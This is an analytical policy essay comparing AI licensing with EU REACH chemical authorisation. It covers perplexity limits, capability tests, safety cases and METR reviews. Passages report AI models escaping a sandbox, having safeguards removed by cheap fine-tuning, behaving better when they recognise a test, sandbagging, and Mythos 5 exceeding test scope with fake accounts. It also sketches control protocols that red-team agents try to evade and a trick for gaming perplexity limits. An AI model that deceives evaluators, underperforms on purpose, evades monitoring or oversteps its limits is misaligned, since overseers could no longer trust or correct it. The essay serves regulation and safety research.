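In November 2026 OpenAI suggested a different yardstick, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, across a huge amount of text. This stage is pretraining. To test the result, they take text the model has not seen and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The pretraining loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

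loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and lower is better. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the scores of 13 of the company's models on text from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for the evaluation group METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits, set by perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone.

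On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, which resembles a licence with the burden of proof on the developer. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored the limit. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the post "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

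Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures. His main objection was that loss measures only pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers and actions and can add a great deal of ability without changing the pretraining loss.

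Kaplan's data support his argument. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. Comparisons within one company are stronger evidence than comparisons between the two, because the companies measured loss on different text and used different settings for the capability tests. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph shows little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed most of the progress between the two models.

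Kaplan expects that a limit would also lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to pursue goals its developers did not intend. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also use the waiting time to find better ways to train models. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that these unused methods could leak, or produce a sudden jump in capabilities once the limit loosened. They also show that a company might cheat by training a very capable model never to use the letter Z. The model would give any text containing that letter a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite. An auditor would spot this trick but might miss a subtler one.

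Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance. They think an outsider could fairly easily build a shared set of test text, which would deal with part of the comparison problem. Kaplan would rather combine several tests with independent evaluators inside the companies. The tests would cover the finished model's abilities, its capacity to evade monitoring, and the share of AI development that AI carries out.

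Perplexity is probably most useful to a licensing authority as a trigger. Developers can forecast it before a training run and measure it during the run, and unlike compute, it reflects improvements in pretraining methods. But the authority cannot use it to determine whether a model has a particular hazardous capability, because no perplexity score corresponds to, for example, being able to break into a bank.

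### The measurement problem

A laboratory can test whether a chemical damages genes by following a published method. One standard OECD test exposes specified strains of bacteria to the chemical and counts the mutants. Two competent laboratories should get similar results, and a result for a pure substance also applies to later batches of it. Scientists still argue about borderline results and about hazards that lack a settled test, such as some kinds of hormone disruption, but the substance they are arguing about stays the same.

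A model's measured ability depends on how testers set up the test, and the tools they provide matter a great deal. In 2024 Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, gave existing language models a debugger, a code browser and a way to run programs, and allowed them several attempts. The best score on one set of memory-error problems rose from 0.05 to 1.00, the maximum.

What a model can do also depends on how much computing power is used to run it. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Bradley Brown and colleagues (2024) let an open-weight model try a set of real programming problems repeatedly. It solved 15.9% of them with one attempt per problem, and found at least one correct solution to 56% with 250 attempts. An attacker can use the same method, since it is usually easy to check whether an exploit works.

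Fine-tuning can add skills to a model or remove its safeguards. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2023) bypassed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do this, and so can the customers of a company that sells fine-tuning as a service.

When a model fails a test for a hazardous capability, the result shows only that it failed with the tools, budget and amount of further training used in that test. A model that fails in January may pass in June because somebody has written better software to run it. The regulator would have to test models in roughly the way a determined attacker would use them and repeat the tests when methods improve, whereas a chemicals agency rarely has to check whether a known carcinogen has acquired a new hazard.

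The tester must also decide whether to leave the safeguards on. The distinction between hazard and risk in REACH suggests turning them off when testing whether a capability should be listed, and judging them later, when the developer applies for a licence. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, would then both need a licence for the same capability, but Fable's stronger safeguards would count in its favour during the application.

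### A draft entry for finding software flaws

An entry on REACH's Authorisation List identifies the substance, the property that justified listing, the exempt uses and the dates. An AI entry would also have to specify the test. The draft entry below covers automated discovery of software flaws. Its numbers are starting points that a regulator would have to adjust after trial runs.

| Part of the entry | Draft text |
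|---|---|
| Capability | Finding previously unknown flaws in widely used software and writing working code to exploit them, with no human help beyond naming the target |
| Reason for listing | Unskilled attackers could break into many systems before the owners can repair them |
| Models that must take the test | Those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, those sold for security work, and any other model that the regulator has grounds to suspect |
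| Test | 50 programs with flaws that the maintainers have confirmed but not published; safeguards off; standard security tools; $1,000 of computing per program; a second run after fine-tuning on public attack code |
| Threshold | Working exploits for at least five programs in either run |
| Exempt uses | Research on isolated computers, up to a fixed amount of computing; verified organisations checking software that they maintain |
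| Dates | New models need a licence before release; developers of existing models have three months to apply |

The scope requires a working exploit because many models can find flaws. Anthropic reported that even much weaker models could repeat the demonstration that led to the June controls on Fable 5. An entry that covered any model able to find a flaw, or to exploit a single known one, would cover much of the market. To exclude those models, the scope also requires a model to succeed several times, on unknown flaws and without human help. The regulator should run the test on older and freely downloadable models before it sets the threshold. If many of them pass, requiring a licence for new models would burden defenders while attackers used the old ones.

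The narrow scope also leaves gaps. For example, it omits tricking employees into revealing passwords, which an attacker could do instead, much as a manufacturer may replace a listed chemical with a similar one that is equally harmful. ECHA usually addresses this by considering similar substances as a group. An AI regulator could group hacking abilities in the same way, though this would mean more applications.

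Unpublished flaws make a fair test because the model cannot have learned the answers during training. But they are valuable to attackers, so the regulator would have to guard them closely and have maintainers repair them soon after the test. It would then need new flaws, and this year's 50 programs might be harder than last year's. Planting artificial flaws in copies of real programs would be safer and easier to repeat, but models might do better or worse on those than on natural flaws, so a mixture seems sensible. The test also has to run on computers that the model cannot escape from. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent got out of a training sandbox, an environment meant to contain it.

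The research exemption copies one in REACH, which covers scientific research only under controlled conditions and below one tonne of a substance a year. Without a similar cap, a company could describe large-scale commercial use as research. The exemption for maintainers has to depend on the organisation's verified identity, because a model cannot reliably determine from source code whether the person asking wrote it, stole it or downloaded it from a public project. Security firms that examine their clients' software would still need a licence, because they work on other people's code and an attacker could easily pose as one of them.

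Listing this capability as slowly as the EU listed chromium trioxide would take far too long. The regulator can save time by writing one entry for the capability and testing each new model against it, whereas the Commission has to list each new substance or group. The regulator could also keep its own version of the EU's candidate list. While it worked out a threshold for a newly suspected ability, developers would have to test for that ability and disclose the results, but would not yet need a licence.

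## What a chemical applicant must prove

An applicant has to show in its dossier how much harm its use of the chemical causes, what society would lose if that use stopped, and why no safer substance or process could replace it. Most of the difficulties have been over whether alternatives exist, because the comparison of costs and benefits nearly always favours the applicant.

### The four parts of a dossier

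The description of use determines what a licence will cover. It also determines which alternatives matter, since a coating that works on a valve may fail on a printing cylinder. The two German plating firms in the European Commission's draft of April 2026 had asked to plate four named kinds of product "and other industrial applications". The European Commission's *European Court of Justice Judgment in Case C-144/21* (2025), a set of questions and answers for applicants, warns against broad phrases such as "various items" or "for demanding sectors". Applicants may group similar products, but an inspector must be able to tell which group a product belongs to.

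The chemical safety report has to estimate how much of the substance reaches workers, neighbours and the environment. The same legal conditions apply in Britain, which kept its own version of REACH after leaving the EU. There, the environment department, Defra, decides on applications after an opinion from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). According to *Authorisation Decision* (Casale, 2024), APPH, a company that plates aircraft parts with chromium in Runcorn, had too few reliable measurements of what its plating operators inhaled, and only one emissions reading a year from 2019 to 2022. HSE accepted the report because tests on the workers suggested that the protective measures were effective. It also recommended regular air sampling, which became a condition of the licence.

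In the analysis of alternatives, the applicant explains whether each substance or technology that might do the same job is safer, works and is one the company could afford. APPH set seven requirements, including hardness and resistance to wear and corrosion. It identified nine candidates and shortlisted two spray-coating methods. One could not coat parts with complicated shapes and still needed certification, and tests of the other were unfinished. HSE was satisfied with this analysis.

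The socio-economic analysis compares what would happen with and without the licence. The applicant must describe a "non-use" scenario, such as closing the plant or moving production abroad. For APPH, HSE estimated that a licence would avoid losses of £50 million to £150 million over 12 years, made up of lost profits, the cost of decommissioning the plant and the social cost of unemployment. HSE put no monetary value on some other effects, including the likely closure of a small local manufacturer that depended on APPH.

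A regulator should be wary of the non-use scenario. The applicant knows far more than the regulator about what it would do after a refusal, and it has an interest in describing the worst case. Its losses can also exceed society's, because a competitor with a safer process might take over its orders, and with them much of the profit and employment.

### What an application costs

Under the Commission's 2015 fee scale, ECHA charged a large company €54,100 for an application covering one substance and one use. A medium-sized company paid €40,575, a small one €24,345 and a micro-enterprise, with fewer than ten staff, €5,410. These fees, which the Commission can adjust for inflation, are usually the smaller part of the cost of applying. In ECHA's surveys of early applicants, an application cost an average of roughly €200,000 per use, though costs varied widely. Applicants spent much of the money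 on consultants and on collecting data.

The fee discount therefore gives small firms limited help. A workshop with a handful of employees needs exposure measurements and an analysis of alternatives just as a car manufacturer does, and it probably has nobody on staff who can produce them. REACHReady's *Applying for an Authorisation* (2024), a guide from a British advisory service, calls the process time-consuming and resource-intensive. It recommends asking ECHA for an information session at least six months before applying.

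Small firms can share the cost by applying jointly or relying on a supplier's application. REACHReady suggests that joint applicants can agree on protective measures and assess alternatives together, but may have to keep their financial data and research plans separate. The European Commission encourages joint applications only if the companies use the substance in the same way and have similar protective measures and exposure levels, so a small firm with an unusual process may find no one to share the cost with.

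### Two routes to a licence

The adequate control route is open to an applicant that can keep exposure below a safe level. For people, this is the derived no-effect level, which toxicologists typically calculate by dividing the highest dose that caused no harm in animal studies by safety factors. For the environment, they estimate a concentration that should not affect wildlife. If exposure stays below these levels for everyone affected, the Commission cannot refuse authorisation on the grounds that the economic benefits are small or that a suitable alternative exists.

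Article 60(3) of REACH bars substances from this route if they cause cancer, damage genes or harm reproduction and scientists cannot determine a safe level of exposure. The same test applies to substances listed because they raise an equivalent level of concern. For many carcinogens that damage DNA, scientists assume that even a very small dose adds some risk. The article also excludes substances that persist in the environment and accumulate in living things. Their concentration can keep rising long after their release, so a low level today does not show that the use is safe.

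Applicants for all these substances must take the socio-economic route. The Commission must refuse them unless they show both that the benefits outweigh the risks and that there are no suitable alternatives. This route applies to chromium trioxide and sodium dichromate, which both contain hexavalent chromium.

### A cancer calculation for hexavalent chromium

To compare risk with benefit, the authorities estimate how many extra cancers the use would cause among workers:

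expected cases = workers × exposure × risk per unit of exposure × years ÷ 40

RAC's 2013 risk figure for hexavalent chromium is 0.004 for each microgram per cubic metre of air (µg/m³) over a working life of 40 years, which is why the formula divides by 40. If 1,000 people breathed 1 µg/m³ at work for that long, about four would be expected to develop lung cancer as a result. RAC extrapolated from workers with much higher exposures and cautioned that its figure might overstate the risk at low exposures. Applicants have continued to use the 2013 figures, for example in a *Chemical Safety Report* (2023) on chromium trioxide submitted in Britain.

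Casale's decision on APPH contains most of the other numbers. Between 7 and 70 workers were directly exposed, and the licence runs for 12 years. HSE thought that at least 90% of exposures in each task were probably below its benchmark of 5 µg/m³, averaged over eight hours. The calculation below assumes every worker is exposed at that benchmark, so it should overstate the harm.

The authorities then put a monetary value on each case:

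value per case = discount factor × (probability of death × value of a statistical life + value of the illness)

The value of a statistical life is based on what people say they would pay to slightly reduce their risk of dying. HSE used €3.5 million to €5 million for this value and €0.41 million for the illness. The table is based on the assumption that four in five cases are fatal, and it leaves out the discount for cancers that appear years later.

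| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed workers | 7 | 70 |
| Exposure | 5 µg/m³ | 5 µg/m³ |
| Risk per µg/m³ over 40 years | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Length of licence | 12 years | 12 years |
| Expected cancers | 0.042 | 0.42 |
| Value per case | €3.2 million | €4.4 million |
| Health cost | €0.13 million | €1.9 million |

HSE estimated the cost to workers at less than £1 million, and the cost to the 455 to 555 people living within a kilometre of the plant at less than £100,000. The estimated benefit was therefore at least 45 times the estimated harm. At the higher value per case, the plant would have to cause 13 or 14 cancers among at most 70 workers for the harm to equal the lowest estimate of the benefit.

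A larger plant would get much the same result, because a bigger workforce raises both the expected number of cancers and the benefits. The calculation gives a health cost of about €2,200 a year for each worker at the benchmark exposure. A plating company will pass if profits and other benefits exceed that amount per exposed worker, as they presumably do at most companies that can afford to apply.

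Exposures can also be far lower. In one opinion on a renewal, ECHA's risk committee estimated the extra lifetime cancer risk at four in a million for the most exposed workers and about seven in a million for local residents. Their estimated risk was higher, although they breathed only 0.00023 µg/m³, because the calculation assumes they breathe it day and night for 70 years.

Comparing total risk with total benefit ignores who bears the risk and who benefits. The plating workers run most of the cancer risk, while the owners and customers receive much of the benefit. REACH partly addresses this through a separate duty on every licence holder to reduce exposure as far as is technically and practically possible. Nothing else protects a worker at a profitable plant from the comparison, in which higher profits can justify a higher risk.

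The European Commission's draft for the two German platers shows how little the risk estimate can affect the outcome. The estimated cancer risks for workers and the public were higher than in comparable applications. The Commission therefore added conditions, including respirator fit tests and technical improvements within 12 months, but still proposed to license the use for 12 years, the period SEAC had recommended.

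A low health cost does not guarantee a licence either. In May 2025 Defra refused an application for chromium trioxide that a trade association had made for Cannock Chemicals. Defra's *Surface Engineering Association Cannock Chemicals AFA048 Decision Report* put the health cost to the four exposed workers at no more than £51,000 and noted limitations in the applicant's data on the risk to them. If preparing this application cost anything like the EU average, it cost several times the estimated health cost.

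### The lead pigments case

The leading judgments on alternatives concern two lead-based pigments, one yellow and one red, used in products such as road markings, cranes and steel bridges. The pigments can cause cancer and harm reproduction. The company DCC Maastricht applied in November 2013 to sell them for six uses. During ECHA's consultation, one respondent indicated that alternatives for all six uses were available in the EU under certain conditions. In the REACH Committee, two member states and Norway said they did not use the pigments for yellow road markings, and one of those states had banned that use 20 years earlier. The committee still backed the authorisation by 23 votes to three, with two abstentions, and the Commission granted it in September 2016.

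The Commission tried to deal with its doubts by attaching conditions to the authorisation. It allowed the pigments only where no alternative performed well enough. It also ordered the company's customers to send evidence to ECHA by June 2017 that they needed the pigments. Sweden, which had voted against the authorisation, challenged it in *Sweden v Commission* (T-837/16), and the EU's General Court annulled it in March 2019.

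The Commission appealed and lost on every point except the immediate effects of the annulment. In *Commission v Sweden* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union found that the condition limiting use merely repeated the legal requirement that no alternative be available, leaving customers to work out whether they met it. The court also found that, under the reporting condition, the Commission would receive evidence on alternatives only after authorising the uses, when it should have settled whether alternatives were available before granting anything.

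On appeal, the Commission argued that the General Court had set an impossible standard of proof, since new information can overturn any scientific assessment. The Court of Justice replied that the law does not require absolute certainty. The Commission can grant an authorisation if the remaining uncertainty is negligible, provided it has examined the application in detail and checked enough reliable information. Neither court put a number on "negligible", so the Commission has to judge in each case whether a remaining doubt could change the answer.

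The Commission also argued that it was entitled to decide how much loss of performance an applicant should accept, and that it had set the acceptable loss at zero. The Court of Justice said that such a rule would be unlawful because it would tend to prevent the replacement of dangerous substances. This seems right, because a company could almost always name some property in which the old substance was better.

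The Commission has since adopted a more demanding test. If an alternative performs somewhat worse, the applicant must show that it or its customers could not cope with the lower performance through "a reasonable additional effort". The Commission also treats an alternative as affordable unless its cost would threaten the viability of the operations concerned, so lower profits alone do not make it unaffordable. According to a Commission note on the judgment, published by ECHA, a company can still get a licence if suitable alternatives exist for others but not for itself. It then needs a substitution plan.

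DCC Maastricht had applied in time, so annulling its authorisation would, on its own, have let it keep selling the pigments while it waited for a new decision. It would also have removed the annual limits of 2,100 tonnes of the yellow pigment and 900 tonnes of the red. The Court of Justice therefore kept the effects of the unlawful decision in place until the Commission replaced it. The Commission refused an authorisation in 2022.

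### The chromium trioxide case

*Parliament v Commission* (C-144/21) concerned gaps in the evidence on both risk and alternatives. In 2020 the Commission authorised several uses of chromium trioxide for a consortium led by Chemservice, whose application covered a large number of sites. The European Parliament sued, and in April 2023 the Court of Justice annulled the authorisation for functional chrome plating, for surface treatment in aerospace and other industries, and for mixing the substance for those uses. A separate authorisation for treating tin-plated steel survived because the Parliament had not challenged it.

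RAC had warned that it could not assess the level of risk because the application had too many shortcomings. The European Ombudsman attributes the annulment to the Commission's failure to take proper account of this uncertainty, which arose because the applicant had not supplied enough information. Nobody can calculate the cancer risk properly without reliable exposure figures. The Commission therefore could not establish that the benefits outweighed the risk, even though they usually do.

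According to the European Commission's questions and answers, applicants' exposure measurements must now represent every site the application covers. If a site has no measurements, the applicant must show that its working conditions and protective measures are sufficiently similar to those at the measured sites. Applicants must also explain why they need each property of the substance and why they need it at that level. For example, a plating company that says its customers would reject a duller finish now needs strong evidence that they would, and that it has tried to persuade them to accept an alternative.

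After the judgment the Commission reviewed the other pending applications and found that 12 did not comply, mostly because applicants had not justified the performance they required. It asked those companies for the missing information. The European Ombudsman doubted that REACH allows applicants to add information after the application deadline, especially once the committees have finished their opinions. The Commission had taken the same view in an earlier decision, writing that accepting late information would amount to "an abuse of process". But these companies had applied before the court clarified what they had to prove, so giving them one chance to respond was probably fair.

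### Grants and refusals

The Commission first refused an application in February 2019, according to the law firm Keller and Heckman's article *Key REACH authorization judgments offer lessons for companies*. By then it had been deciding on applications for about five years. It later gave the European Ombudsman seven examples of cases in which it had proposed to refuse or withdraw an authorisation. Five ended in a decision against the company: one on the lead pigments, two on coal-tar pitch and two on sodium dichromate. In the other two, the applicants withdrew before the Commission could adopt the refusal.

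Together with the 2019 case, this makes at least six negative decisions. By comparison, the Commission prepared more than 90 authorisation decisions in 2024, up from 10 to 20 a year when the system began, according to Servia in *European Commission will be more transparent in its decisions on authorisation*.

The European Commission's *REACH Authorisation Decisions* (2026), a list updated in March, supports the same conclusion. For the first seven substances listed, which include plasticisers, pigments and a flame retardant, the Commission granted 14 authorisations and refused one. The 14 include the lead pigments authorisation that the courts annulled. Applicants withdrew another five applications. Most of these decisions date from before the 2019 judgment, so they are weak evidence of how strict the Commission is now. The number of refusals also understates how many applicants fail, because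 a company can withdraw once it expects to lose.

The refusal of an application from Ilario Ormezzano, an Italian supplier, shows the newer approach. In March 2016 the company applied to repackage sodium dichromate, which fixes dye to fibre, and supply it for dyeing wool in dark colours. According to the European Parliament, it had 11 customers that made dyes or dyed wool. RAC found that the safety measures did not protect workers adequately and recommended extra conditions. SEAC found at least two groups of alternatives on the EU market but thought they would most likely not work for these customers.

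The Commission first drafted a decision to grant the authorisation. In November 2018 the Parliament called for a refusal, mainly because it doubted the assessment of alternatives. After the General Court's judgment in 2019, the Commission asked the company for a substitution plan and SEAC issued a further opinion. The Commission refused the application in May 2024, more than eight years after the company applied.

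The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 13.5.2024 refusing an authorisation* (2024) found that the applicant had not met its burden of proving that no suitable alternatives were available. SEAC had concluded that the applicant had none, but it had also recorded several doubts. The company claimed that the alternatives gave poorer colour and less resistance to creasing and stretching, but it did not link these claims to particular products. It resolved some of SEAC's doubts during the procedure, but the Commission did not consider the rest negligible. Because the company had not met its burden of proof on alternatives, the Commission did not need to compare the benefits of the use with the risk.

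In 2017, another Italian company, Gruppo Colle, obtained a licence to use the same chemical for the same kind of dyeing. When it applied for renewal, it was already using alternatives in 65% of its dye formulations. It argued that it still needed sodium dichromate for the other 35%, which it used on special wools. SEAC was not convinced that there were no alternatives for these formulations, and it found the company's substitution plan not credible. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 11.9.2023 withdrawing an authorisation* (2023) ended the licence. A company with Gruppo Colle's 2017 application would probably have found it much harder to get a licence after the court rulings.

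### Was the Commission too lenient?

The Commission denies that it has been lenient. It told the European Ombudsman that RAC and SEAC had given positive opinions on almost all the applications processed so far. Servia quotes the Commission's warning that a swift refusal in such cases "would certainly end up in legal challenges". The Commission has some reason to worry, because under EU case law it may depart from a committee's opinion only on the basis of a supplementary opinion or other evidence of at least equal weight.

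ECHA's *Socio-economic impacts of REACH authorisations* (2021) also gives the Commission some support. It examines 24 authorisations that had come up for review. The amount of listed substances covered fell from 19,000 tonnes in the original applications to 900 tonnes at the review stage. Companies may therefore give up a substance even though the Commission rarely refuses authorisation. But a few large users could account for most of the fall, and some may have stopped for reasons unrelated to REACH. In a study completed before the Court of Justice ruled in either case, Wirth and colleagues also concluded that the authorisation system was generally achieving its aims.

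Critics argue that the Commission applied the wrong test from the beginning. After the 2021 judgment, the campaign groups ClientEarth and ChemSec wrote to the EU's internal market commissioner. In ClientEarth's *Judgment of the EU Court requires change of approach to chemical authorisation*, they call the unlawful decision "the tip of the iceberg" of a lenient policy. The European Ombudsman also noticed an inconsistency in the Commission's defence. The Commission denied being lenient but said it "no longer" uses conditions to repair serious flaws in applications it ought to refuse, which implies that it used to do so.

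The Ombudsman points out that the Commission must consider everything in the committees' opinions, including the doubts. The courts annulled authorisations that the Commission had based on favourable conclusions without giving enough weight to those doubts. The critics have the better argument about past decisions. The Commission's refusal of Ormezzano's application also weakens its claim that favourable opinions prevent it from refusing, since it based that refusal largely on doubts that SEAC had recorded.

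The committees could make such refusals easier. SEAC can conclude that an applicant has no suitable alternative, then list doubts that undermine the conclusion and leave the Commission to decide how serious they are. If SEAC had to state whether each remaining doubt was negligible, and why, the Commission would have a firmer basis for a refusal, and applicants would know what evidence they still had to provide.

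## What an AI applicant could prove

An AI developer applying for a licence would have to describe its model and the intended use, as a chemical company does for a substance. Instead of a chemical safety report, it could submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Leading developers have started to write such documents, and the evaluation group METR reviewed several in 2026. METR generally agreed that the risk was low, but twice found that the document's evidence did not establish this.

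### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts from a claim specific enough to be proved wrong. A developer might claim, for example, that releasing its model to the public with the safeguards on will not enable people without hacking skills to break into widely used software. The developer then divides that claim into smaller ones, such as that the safeguards block requests for attack code and that the company would notice if somebody got round them. It keeps dividing until each claim can be supported by evidence, such as a test result or a monitoring record. It also sets out an argument for why the evidence, if correct, shows that the main claim is true, so a reviewer can object to a particular step.

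Britain has required safety cases from offshore oil and gas operators since 1992, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. But safety cases can go badly wrong. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave examined the safety case for the Nimrod, a military aircraft, after one exploded over Afghanistan in 2006 and killed all 14 people on board. He found that the people responsible for it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An AI developer waiting to sell a finished model would be under pressure to assume that the model was safe.

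In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company treats full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because models become complex in new ways at each level of ability. If a government licensed training, the developer could update its safety case at set points during the run, which would be more informative than a forecast made beforehand.

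The most detailed public example is probably Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). It deals separately with misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend), automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The argument about misalignment rests on eight claims, which Anthropic words according to its confidence in each. It thinks its models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it does not know about. If they did, it thinks it would be only "somewhat likely" to mitigate the catastrophic harm. The argument therefore depends heavily on the models having no such hidden misalignment.

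### Inability, safeguards and aims

The simplest argument is that the model cannot do the dangerous thing. The developer needs to test the model with everything a determined attacker would give it, and the model should fail by a clear margin. One measure of that margin is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete about half the time. METR (2026) used its own time horizon measurement when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

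This argument is getting harder to make. A blog post on cybersecurity, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that the models score so close to the maximum that the tests no longer show what the models cannot do.

A developer whose model does have a hazardous capability can argue that its safeguards prevent misuse. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) describes how to support that argument. A team of testers tries to get around the safeguards, and the developer records how much time and skill this takes. The developer uses the result to estimate how many real attackers would give up, then keeps testing after release so it can respond if the safeguards weaken.

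The effort matters because attackers can try again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past a classifier, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer therefore also needs to show that it detects repeated attempts and closes the account. It must also show that the safeguards are running. In the chemical and biological weapons section of its August report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier.

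Safeguards can also protect against the model itself. *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (Korbak et al., 2025) considers a company that uses an AI agent internally and fears that the agent might steal data. The company has testers build a version of the agent that tries to steal data, then checks whether its monitoring catches the attempts. If it does, the company does not need to show that the real agent has good aims, but it does need to show that the testers' version was at least as good at evading the monitoring as the real agent would be.

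Few of these safeguards help the developer of an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the model can remove them. That developer has to show that the model lacks the hazardous capability, even after further training.

The remaining argument is that the model does not pursue harmful aims, so it would not cause a catastrophe even if it could. This argument does not cover malicious users, and it matters most for a model that acts on its own, including inside the company that built it. The evaluation organisation Apollo Research has divided the argument into four claims that it plans to check at OpenAI (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*): training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not provoke it, models have not attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

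Several lines of evidence strengthen a case only if they can fail separately. If two checks each have a one in ten chance of missing a harmful aim, and their failures are independent, both will miss it one time in a hundred. But if a model can defeat both checks by recognising that it is being observed, the chance that both miss it stays at one in ten.

### METR's review of Anthropic's case

In October 2026 METR examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Anthropic's previous report had made the more confident claim that the risk was "very low". In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the July claim as their best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment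 training.

This should worry an applicant, because the argument from limited ability weakens as models improve. A licence granted on that basis would be sound for the models METR considered, but the developer could not reuse the argument for a much stronger successor.

The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A licensing authority would therefore need the full document, even if it let the developer publish a shorter one.

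Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it did neither. A closer inspection might have resolved some of their doubts or raised others.

METR reached a similar verdict in May on an earlier Anthropic report, which argued that the catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. Part of the evidence was a survey of how people used the model. METR (2026) criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because its own evaluations, and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field, supported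 the conclusion.

A licensing law would have to settle whether the authority may use evidence from outside the applicant's dossier. If it may, a correct claim can succeed despite a poor dossier, but developers have less reason to produce good ones. The authority could accept outside evidence for its decision while requiring the applicant to correct the dossier by a fixed date.

In November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August version of the same argument. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. If a licence condition depended on such a threshold, for example by requiring extra security or a new application once a model crossed it, the authority could not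 leave the developer to decide when that had happened.

### Why test results can mislead

METR's doubt about Anthropic's methods reflects the general problem that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In 2025 researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, not to take covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from the user. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But the trained models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered the reasoning to strengthen this awareness, the rate of covert actions fell, and when they removed the awareness, the rate rose. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests.

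The same uncertainty affected official tests in 2026. Anthropic's Mythos 5 behaved badly in an evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute, and newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because they were better trained or because they were aware of being evaluated. An applicant could hardly rely on such a result unless it could rule out the second explanation.

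A model may also perform below its ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #194*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. Fine-tuning can partly check for this. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained models to conceal an ability unless the prompt contained a password, and found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often restored it. This works only if testers have good demonstrations, which they may lack for a task that no person can yet do.

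Small samples are a more ordinary weakness. In the institute's evaluation, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Even if the model had stayed within scope in all 43 runs, the institute could have ruled out only an out-of-scope rate above about 7%, with 95% confidence. To rule out a rate above 0.01%, it would have needed about 30,000 clean runs that were independent and resembled real use.

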